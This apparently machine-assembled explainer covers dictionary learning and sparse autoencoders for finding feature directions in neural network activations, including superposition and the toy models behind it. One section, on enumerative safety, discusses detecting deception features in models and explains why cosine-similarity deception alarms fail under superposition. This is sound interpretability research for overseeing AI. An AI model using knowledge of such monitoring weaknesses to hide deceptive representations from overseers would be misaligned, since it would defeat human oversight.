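# Dictionary learning for finding feature directions in neural network activations without labels

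## Activations, features and superposition

Dictionary learning, applied to neural networks, is a method for finding meaningful directions in a network's activations without labels or a list of concepts to look for. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal workings. The method relies on the hypotheses that each activation vector is a sum of a few features and that there are more features than the vector has dimensions.

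### What a network computes at one layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned during training, adds some constants, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting list for one position in the input is the activation vector at that layer. An activation vector of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space, and a neuron is one coordinate of that space.

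Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. They expand the residual-stream vector into a longer vector, apply a ReLU or a similar function to every entry, and shrink the result back to the original width. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer whose single MLP layer has 512 neurons, so each token yields an activation vector of 512 numbers there.

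The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Multiplying everything written to the stream by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse wherever the network reads from it, changes the coordinates but not the function the network computes. MLP neurons, however, form what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. This makes features more likely to align with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

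### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog's snout. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature *i* has a fixed direction *w*ᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector *h* is roughly a weighted sum of these directions:

*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ

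Here *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on this input, and it is zero when the feature is absent. The network may need several non-linear layers to compute whether a text is in French. Only the last step, adding the French direction scaled by the feature's strength, has to be linear.

The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have their own direction. Directions also suit the way networks are built. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A feature stored in a more complicated way would need extra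 layers to extract.

A feature is harder to define than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because half-cat-half-car would qualify as readily as cat. The second, any property a human can understand, excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They settled loosely on the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

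### Neurons that respond to several things

Some features have their own neuron. Vision networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves at one orientation and to very little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time is not enough to find every feature.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron, labelled 4e:55, in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was responding to a shape these have in common, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it excites the neuron strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. In the one-layer language model of Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron responds to academic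 citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Neurons with several meanings make a network hard to interpret, and connections between them make it harder. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. Some neurons must then respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds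 to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues found that a model can achieve lower loss with a polysemantic neuron, one that fires for more than one feature, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token from four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

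### The toy model

To show that superposition can happen, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely and fed it artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input *x* is a list of *n* feature strengths. Every entry is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other entries. The network has to push this list through a hidden layer with only *m* dimensions, fewer than *n*, and rebuild it on the other side:

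*h* = *Wx*, then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction *w*ᵢ that represents feature *i* in the network. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives the dot product of *h* with each direction, which measures how much of that direction *h* contains. The bias *b* shifts each result, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error in each feature weighted by its importance *I*ᵢ, Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², summed over the inputs. The importances represent the fact that some features help a real network's predictions far more than others.

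The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* shows whether features share space. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, near 1 for a feature the network keeps and near 0 for one it drops. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different directions. If it is not zero, activating one feature produces a false reading of the other, which is called interference.

The number of features a network represents depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When all the features are always present, the network represents only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it represents four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions along two perpendicular lines. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger versions, up to 80 features in 20 dimensions,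 behaved in much the same way. Without the final ReLU, the network represents only the *m* most important features at any sparsity, where *m* is the number of hidden dimensions.

Storing two features in one number can produce less error than storing only one of them. In the smallest example, Shi and colleagues take two on-off features, each present with probability *p* independently of the other, and store them as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is on, and a negative *h* means the second is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the decoder reports neither. This happens with probability *p*² and produces two errors, so the expected total error is 2*p*². Storing only the first feature and always reporting the second as absent gives an expected error of *p*. Sharing therefore produces less error whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature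 is present 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

The ReLU is essential here because any purely linear read-out of *h* explains at most half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features become.

The same reasoning applies to the full model. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. As sparsity rises, inputs with two or more active features become so rare that inputs with exactly one account for nearly all the loss that matters. On those inputs, interference from feature *i* onto an absent feature *j* adds to the loss only if *w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ is above zero. A negative dot product therefore adds no loss, which explains the opposite pairs. A slightly negative bias can cancel a small positive dot product, though it also shrinks the true signal a little. Without the ReLU, interference of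 either sign adds to the error, and extra features are never worth keeping.

With two features and one dimension, a network either drops the second feature, stores it opposite the first, or gives it the whole dimension. The network switches abruptly between these arrangements with small changes in the features' sparsity or relative importance.

A plane has room for few nearly perpendicular directions. At most *m* directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in *m* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *m*. A layer with thousands of dimensions could therefore represent a very large number of features with only slight overlap between any two.

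The toy model's least realistic assumption is that features are independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct its input. For example, the presence of "December" contributed to the correct reconstruction of "Christmas". When the bottleneck was tight, or when training penalized large weights, related words formed clusters and the months formed a circle. These results suggest that interference is pure noise, which a network limits by spreading its features apart, when features are rare and unrelated, but that it can also help reconstruction when they are not.

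### From toy models to large ones

In the toy model, anyone can confirm superposition by inspecting *W*. A large language model has no equivalent matrix to inspect, because nobody knows its features in advance. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A year later, Bricken and colleagues still called superposition a hypothesized phenomenon, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

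Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) are more confident, and in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* they see ample evidence of superposition in trained networks. One of their examples is the embedding of the word "tie", whose most important components are close to words for clothing and for competition records. They also cite sparse autoencoders, now the most common form of dictionary learning in this field, which have split the activations of language models into recognisable concepts. This second kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sparse autoencoder is designed to return a sparse decomposition, whether or not the network is organised that way. The case for superposition in large models remains an inference from the facts that they have far more things to represent than neurons, that many of these things are rare, and that polysemantic neurons are common.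 Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes, and critics argued in 2026 that researchers had been too quick to diagnose superposition.

### Three directions in a plane

One small example will be useful throughout. Take three features, call them red, green and blue, and store them in two dimensions along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

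| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| green | −1/2 | √3/2 ≈ 0.87 |
| blue | −1/2 | −√3/2 ≈ −0.87 |

According to Elhage and colleagues, this is the best way to arrange three equally important and equally rare features in a plane. If only one feature is active at a time, with varying strength, every activation vector lies on one of three rays from the origin.

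We can treat the two coordinates as neurons. The first is non-zero whichever feature is active. It is positive only for red, but green and blue of equal strength give it the same value. The second does not respond to red, but responds to green and blue with opposite signs. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature, so someone who catalogued the inputs that each responds to would conclude that both are polysemantic.

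The feature directions themselves recover the correct strengths. The dot product of any two of them is −1/2. If only red is active, with strength *t*, the activation's dot products with the red, green and blue directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and a ReLU turns these into *t*, 0 and 0.

The scheme becomes less accurate when features are active at the same time. With red at strength 1 and green at 0.4, the same read-out gives 0.8 for red and 0 for green. A decoder designed for at most two active features can still recover both strengths exactly, but exact recovery is no longer possible when all three can be active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), land on the same point of the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart.

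All of this decoding assumes that the three directions are known. With a trained network, a researcher has only the points.

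## Why features are sought without labels, and the proposal to use dictionary learning

A researcher who knows which concept to look for can use labels to find its direction. In the three-colour example, suppose the researcher labels every point as red or not red and fits the straight line that best separates the two groups. By symmetry the line is vertical, and the direction perpendicular to it is (1, 0), the red direction. A classifier trained on activations and labels for one chosen concept is called a probe.

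The probe does not reveal that green and blue exist. Its accuracy also does not show that the labelled concept is one of the network's features. Someone who labelled the same points "green or blue" and "neither" would get an equally accurate probe along (−1, 0), but no feature has that direction.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, made a similar complaint about research on language models. Most attempts to interpret transformers at the time used probes for standard linguistic categories, such as parts of speech. Yun and colleagues mainly objected that a probe can only confirm structure somebody already expected. They also argued that probing tasks are too simple to reflect what a model can do, and that probes make it hard to locate where in the network a representation arises.

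### A list of everything a model represents

This matters more for safety than for linguistics, because nobody may have thought to label a dangerous behaviour. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Showing that something never happens requires a claim about everything in the model, and they thought a list of all its features would be a significant step towards one. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", since it would include features that no one had thought to look for. They called this idea enumerative safety.

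They noted in a footnote that a complete list of features would make it easy to check whether a model has a "deceptive behavior" feature, but that the answer would prove little. Any model that represents the world well has to represent bad behaviour too. A model that summarises a novel about a con man, for example, needs some representation of deception. Elhage and colleagues suggested the more careful claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out particular computations. Supporting that claim requires knowing what the features do as well as which ones exist. Any argument from absence also depends on how complete the list is, because an incomplete list could omit a relevant feature.

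If a network had no superposition and its features aligned with neurons, listing the neurons would list the features. When there is superposition, researchers must first find the feature directions. They can then usually work out which few features produced a given activation vector, and rewrite that vector as the longer, sparser one of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and undoing superposition as the same problem.

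Superposition also makes simpler safety checks unreliable. One such check raises an alarm when a new activation vector has a high cosine similarity with vectors from known examples of deception. But the directions of unrelated features can also have positive cosine similarity. When the toy model arranges five features as a pentagon in a plane, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so the activation vector for an input with only one feature has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with each neighbouring feature's direction.

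### Why principal component analysis cannot do the job

The standard way to find directions in data without labels is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. In a *d*-dimensional space it returns at most *d* directions, all at right angles to each other. A network in superposition has more than *d* feature directions, so PCA cannot return all of them however much data it has.

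PCA can fail to find even one feature direction. Suppose red, green and blue are equally common and equally strong, and only one is active at a time. The squares of their first coordinates add up to 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, and the squares of their second coordinates add up to 0 + ¾ + ¾ = 1.5. The points vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair of directions. At most one of the two can lie along a feature.

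Elhage and colleagues point out that finding a feature, deleting its direction and searching what remains does not work either. Deleting the red direction sets every first coordinate to zero. Green and blue then point in opposite directions along the vertical axis, and a search would return (0, 1) for green, 30 degrees from its true direction.

PCA falls short because it uses only correlations between pairs of coordinates, which completely describe a Gaussian cloud of points but not data made from sparse parts. The neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), illustrated this by computing the 64 principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes. They then considered images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but with the alignment between the waves scrambled, which turns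 a scene with edges into noise. The components looked identical, so PCA had found no structure specific to the photographs.

### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues proposed three approaches. The first is to train models that have no superposition. The second is to take an ordinary model and find its overcomplete set of directions after training. The third combines these by training a model with less superposition and then decoding what is left.

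Adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations is enough to prevent superposition in the toy model, but the loss goes up because the network drops its less important features. The toy-model researchers expected language models to perform much worse without superposition. These models store information about many people with a modest public presence, including several of the researchers, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If each such person needed a dedicated neuron, the model would have to be much bigger.

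That estimate assumes that models are limited by their number of neurons, but Elhage and colleagues argued that the real limit is computation. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In the extreme case, a model would run only the neurons that fire. Splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would then require no extra computation, and superposition would probably stop being worthwhile. They offered this as a reason to think that competitive models without superposition might be possible, not as a design.

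The combined approach relies on the loss curve being flat near its minimum. Training should settle at the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, so reducing superposition slightly should barely increase the loss. Nobody knew, however, how much easier this would make the decoding.

Finding the directions afterwards leaves the model alone, so it cannot harm performance. This is the approach that became dictionary learning.

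### The problem as a factorisation

Run the network on *N* inputs and stack the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix *H*, with *N* rows and *d* columns. If the network has *n* features, the task is to find matrices *A* and *B* such that

*H* ≈ *AB*, with *A* sparse.

Each row of *B* is a feature direction, so *B* has *n* rows and *d* columns. *A* has *N* rows and *n* columns, and holds the strength of every feature on every input. Each row of *H* is then a weighted sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. With the three colour directions as the rows of *B*, three inputs might look like this:

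| Input | Row of *H* | Row of *A* (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| red at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| green at strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| red at 1 and green at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | (1, 0.4, 0) |

The researcher sees only the middle column and has to work out both the last column and the three directions.

If *A* did not have to be sparse, setting *A* equal to *H* and *B* to the identity matrix would trivially reproduce the data, with the neurons as the directions. Infinitely many other factorisations would fit equally well, because for any invertible matrix *M* the product of *AM* and *M*⁻¹*B* is also *AB*. Sparsity gives a reason to prefer some factorisations over others. For example, describing a green point takes two non-zero numbers if the directions are the neurons, but only one if green is itself a direction. Whether sparsity leaves only one possible answer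 is a separate mathematical question.

Finding *A* would be hard even if *B* were known. Each activation vector gives *d* equations for *n* unknown strengths, and *n* is larger than *d*, so ordinary algebra cannot determine the strengths. Assuming that most of them are zero often makes it possible to find them, an approach mathematicians call compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. When *B* is also unknown, neuroscientists call the problem sparse coding and computer scientists call it dictionary learning.

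Elhage and colleagues foresaw several difficulties in applying this to a real network. One is that the number of feature directions, *n*, is unknown. The number of neurons determines *n* in a model without superposition, but with superposition the researcher has to choose how many directions to look for.

Another difficulty is size. For a large language model, they imagined a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, which has at least 10¹⁵ entries, and a dictionary with perhaps a thousand or more times as many directions as neurons. They considered this a major engineering problem, and a different one from training large models, which AI companies already knew how to do.

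They also worried that the decoder would have to handle whatever superposition the model had. During training, interference between features raises the loss, which pushes the model towards less superposition. After training, that pressure is gone and the interference is fixed in the weights.

The directions that dictionary learning finds are "virtual neurons" rather than components of the network. A researcher can read a real neuron's incoming and outgoing weights directly, but has to trace a direction's effect through the weights of many real neurons to find out what it does.

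A successful factorisation therefore isn't enough. Bricken and colleagues later set out three conditions for a useful one. People must be able to describe when each feature is active, and changing a feature should affect later computation in a way that fits that description. The features must also account for a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss.

### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

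Researchers at the AI company Anthropic led both the toy-model work and the later work by Bricken and colleagues. In 2022 they thought that training a model without superposition would be expensive but possible, and that even a weak one would be useful for research. By October 2023 they had concluded that this approach would not work for language models.

The decision to use dictionary learning followed several attempts to train models with sparse activations. The most extreme attempt allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

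Their explanation was the one-neuron model, in which a mixed neuron that fires for two of the four features gives a lower loss (0.69) than a pure neuron that fires for one (0.82). The loss is cross-entropy, which language models train on and which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The mixed neuron does better because it is on exactly half the time, so its state carries one bit of information about the next token, compared with 0.81 bits for the pure neuron. The same reasoning applies to a wide layer in which one neuron fires at a time. Each neuron can lower the loss by also firing for features the model would otherwise ignore.

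This result depends on the loss. If squared error replaces cross-entropy in the same example, both neurons have a loss of exactly ½, so training favours neither. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that squared error can remove the problem, and can favour pure neurons under some conditions, but language models are not trained with it. Dictionary-learning methods usually use squared error because they reconstruct activation vectors, so the counterexample is not an objection to them.

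The counterexample shows that sparse activations do not guarantee pure neurons, so a sparsity penalty alone cannot be relied on to solve the problem. But the counterexample depends on neurons being scarce. With four neurons instead of one, the model could give each feature its own and bring the loss to zero. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a similar result for larger toy models in a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues. They gave the models many neurons, changed the initialisation and training, and obtained pure neurons, apparently with no trade-off in some limits. The case against this approach for language models therefore rests partly on the superposition hypothesis itself, the plausible belief that their features far outnumber their neurons.

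Neurons could still be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including perpendicular features that are not aligned with the neurons, non-linear representations, and compositional representations that do not consist of features at all. Dictionary learning can in principle handle perpendicular features, since it does not require features to align with neurons, but it assumes that features exist and are linear.

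### Dictionary learning before 2022

Dictionary learning is much older than the toy models of 2022 and Anthropic's sparse autoencoders of 2023. Researchers had used it to look for meaning inside language models before that work.

Olshausen and Field wanted to explain the brain. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and nobody had derived a full set of such responses from the statistics of natural images. They proposed that the visual system describes each image with a small number of elements from a large set. To test the idea, they wrote an image patch *I* as a weighted sum of patterns *φ*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimised

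(*I* − Σ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*),

where the squared term adds up the error over all pixels, *σ* is a scaling constant, and *S* is a cost that favours a few large strengths over many small ones. The constant *λ* sets how much sparsity matters. They tried three forms of *S*, including the absolute value, and got similar results with each.

They first tested the method on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered the patterns, including ones that were not perpendicular. They then ran it on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 learned patterns were small oriented edges resembling the responses of simple cells, although nothing in the algorithm specified edges.

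This run learned 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete in the sense that matters for superposition. The algorithm also allowed larger sets, which Olshausen and Field (1997) studied in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. They found that when patterns overlap, the code uses only those needed for a given image, so the patterns' strengths are no longer a purely linear function of the input.

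Olshausen and Field treated neurons as a sparse description of the outside world, whereas interpretability researchers treat neuron activations as dense data and look for a sparse description of them.

Work on word embeddings extended dictionary learning from images to the representations inside a language system. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that when an algorithm gives a word with several meanings only one vector, that vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors the separate senses would have had, with weights proportional to how often each sense occurs. Elhage and colleagues call this paper the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

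Arora and colleagues tested the claim with invented words. They chose random pairs of real words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and learned a vector for the new word. Because they had created the ambiguity, they knew the vectors of both "senses". With GloVe, a standard embedding method, the learned vectors for ten pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted averages. Even with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was 0.77.

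The remaining problem was to find the senses of a real word. A vector for "tie" can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the senses cannot be recovered from that vector alone. They therefore split the vectors for all the words at once, using a shared set of directions. The clothing sense of "tie" should use the same direction as "jacket" and "shoe", and the sporting sense the same direction as other words about matches. This is the factorisation above, with word vectors as the rows of *H*. They ran a classical algorithm on 300-dimensional vectors and obtained about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse. Each word could use at most five of them.

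The five atoms for "tie" lie near words for clothing, league seasons, drawn football scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The first four make sense, but the singers are a kind of mistake that Arora and colleagues say is common in the last atom or two for each word. They also tested the system by showing it 20 possible senses of an ambiguous word, some true and some belonging to other words, and having it pick four. About 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. The test does not measure the atoms alone, because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to represent every sense and the scoring also used the original word vectors.

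Arora and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Manaal Faruqui and co-workers with using sparse coding to turn word embeddings into useful features for language tasks. *xSense* (2018) describes a neural network that learns a sparse code for word vectors, also with the aim of separating word senses. After training, the network's decoder matrix serves as the dictionary, which is similar to how a sparse autoencoder stores its directions.

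A word embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while a transformer's vector for the word depends on the context. In 2021, Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied dictionary learning to these contextual vectors. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 numbers. A shared dictionary made sense because each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, so a direction written early can persist to the last layer. They required every direction's strength to be zero or positive.

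One latent responded to "left" as a verb meaning "departed". At the input layer it was no more active for the verb than for other uses of "left", such as "left wing", but by layer 4 its activation nearly separated the two groups. A classifier that used only this activation to identify the verb had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained on part-of-speech labels. Yun and colleagues learned the latent's direction from unlabelled data, but the comparison favours it because they used labels to fit the classifier and had already found a latent that suited the task.

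Another latent gives a better reason to search without labels. It responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations at layers 4 and 6 matched this pattern, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A linguist would probably not think to build a probe for this pattern, which Yun and colleagues described as unexpected.

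They also edited sentences to check their interpretations. A latent for runs of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a music review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. Replacing the praise with negative adjectives lowered the activation only to 8.2, so the latent was not mainly for enthusiasm. Hiding most of the adjectives lowered it to 5.3, and an unrelated sentence gave zero. These selected examples show that dictionary learning had found unanticipated patterns in a transformer more than a year before the toy-model paper appeared, but they do not show what share of the dictionary has a clear meaning.

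The toy models gave researchers reason to expect that such directions exist, and they hoped to find a complete list of them. The next version of the web edition by Elhage and colleagues mentions that Lee Sharkey and co-workers had early success recovering features from toy models with a sparse autoencoder.

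## From classical algorithms to the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a fast approximation to classical dictionary learning, which solves two nested problems. The inner problem is toہold the dictionary fixed and find an activation vector's sparse code, meaning the strengths of the few dictionary directions that rebuild the vector. The outer problem is to improve the dictionary given those codes.

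### Finding the codes

The dictionary is a matrix *D* with one direction per column, and the code for an activation vector *h* is a list of strengths *a*, one per direction. The code should make *Da* close to *h* while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Finding the best code exactly is impractical for a large dictionary, so classical methods use shortcuts.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy shortcut that adds one direction at a time. In the colour example, the point (0.8, 0.35) is red at strength 1 plus green at strength 0.4. Its dot products with red, green and blue are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so if only positive strengths are allowed, the algorithm picks red first. Subtracting 0.8 of red leaves (0, 0.35), which has its largest dot product, 0.3, with green, so the algorithm adds green next. Fitting red and green together then gives strengths of exactly 1 and 0.4.

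Another shortcut replaces the number of active directions with the L1 penalty, which is much easier to minimise. The loss for one activation vector becomes

½‖*h* − *Da*‖² + *λ* Σ|*a*ᵢ|,

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector and *λ* is again the weight on sparsity. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with every strength at zero and repeats one update. For positive strengths the update is

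*a* ← ReLU(*a* + *ηD*ᵀ(*h* − *Da*) − *ηλ*).

The term *h* − *Da* is the part of the vector that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by *D*ᵀ measures how much of each direction remains in it, and *η* is the step size. Subtracting *ηλ* and applying the ReLU sets any strength below *ηλ* to zero.

With *η* = 2/3 and a tiny *λ*, the first round on the same point gives red 0.53 and green 0, because red hides green at first. The second gives red 0.71 and green 0.11, and after a dozen rounds both strengths are within 0.01 of the right answer. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses FISTA, a faster version of this algorithm.

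### Improving the dictionary

K-SVD, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give as an example of the classical approach, alternates between the two problems:

1. Find a sparse code for every training vector with the current dictionary, for example by matching pursuit.
2. Choose one direction and collect the vectors whose codes use it. Subtract from each what the other directions contribute.
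3. Replace the chosen direction with the unit vector that best fits these remainders, and adjust its strengths to match. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the best fit directly.
4. Do the same for every other direction, then go back to step 1.

Suppose the dictionary has the right directions for red and blue but has (0, 1) for green, the mistake that came from deleting the red direction and searching again. Suppose also that each code can use only one direction. A green point of strength *t* has a dot product of 0.87*t* with (0, 1) and −0.5*t* with each of the others, so its code uses (0, 1). Every point whose code uses (0, 1) therefore lies on the true green ray, so a single update replaces (0, 1) with the best-fitting unit vector, (−0.5, 0.87), and removes the 30-degree error.

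Finding the directions is harder when inputs mix several features. Wrong directions then produce wrong codes, which distort the next set of directions. Alternating between updating the codes and updating the directions can get stuck at a dictionary that neither step improves, even though a better one exists.

### Why Anthropic chose a weaker method

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and found that they had significant problems with overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new data. They also wanted a method that could handle very large datasets, because they believed a model trained on varied text would have many rare features. They eventually used 8 billion activation vectors for a layer of just 512 neurons. K-SVD has to solve a separate problem for each vector in every round, and Nelson and colleagues write that classical methods in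 general do not scale to the millions or billions of tokens that modern models require.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also raises the concern that iterative methods might be "too strong", because they could recover features that the model itself cannot access. A neuron in the next layer takes only one weighted sum of its inputs, so the model may never use a feature that takes dozens of iterations to recover, even if the activation vector contains it. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has almost the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as able to recover features as the model is.

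A calculation by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggests that the choice between a non-linear solver and a linear read-out could matter in practice. If 100 of a million features are active at once, an iterative non-linear solver needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover their strengths, while a linear read-out, which computes a single weighted sum for each feature, needs roughly 20,000. These figures leave out constant factors, but a typical transformer's 4,096 dimensions fall well between them. Such a model could therefore hold features whose strengths the solver can recover but the linear read-out cannot.

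The argument for simple encoders has weak points. Bricken and colleagues point out that a neural network isn't solving the NP-hard problem exactly, but practical classical algorithms aren't either, because they use shortcuts. A transformer also has many layers, so it could spread a difficult read-out over several of them. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the limit to simple encoders too restrictive, because the activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. That explains how a model could write complicated features, but not whether later layers can read them, which is the original concern. A more direct test is Bricken and colleagues' condition that changing a latent should have the expected effect on later computation, whichever algorithm found it.

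### The sparse autoencoder step by step

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, chose a sparse autoencoder with one hidden layer because it was among the simplest and most scalable forms of sparse coding. The version Bricken and colleagues used became the baseline for later work.

The training data are activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages of text, took the vectors for 250 tokens from each passage, and shuffled them so that each batch came from many passages.

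The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list of latent activations *a*:

*a* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

The vector *b* is a learned centre for the data. Each row of *W* belongs to one latent, and the row's dot product with the centred vector measures how strongly that latent responds. Each latent also has a bias in *c*. If the bias is negative, the latent stays at zero unless the dot product is large enough to make their sum positive.

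The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of *D*, and adds the centre back:

*ĥ* = *Da* + *b*

Training minimises the squared error plus the L1 penalty, averaged over the data:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*a*ᵢ|

The penalty uses L1 rather than L0, the number of active latents, because L0 changes in jumps and is flat between them, so gradient descent can't reduce it.

The encoder closely resembles the first round of ISTA. Starting from zero, that round computes ReLU(*ηD*ᵀ*h* − *ηλ*), which is the encoder's formula with *W* = *ηD*ᵀ, every entry of *c* equal to −*ηλ*, and no centring. A sparse autoencoder stops after one round, but it can learn better weights for that round. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so there is no separate step for updating the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 vectors for a million updates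 and never repeated a vector.

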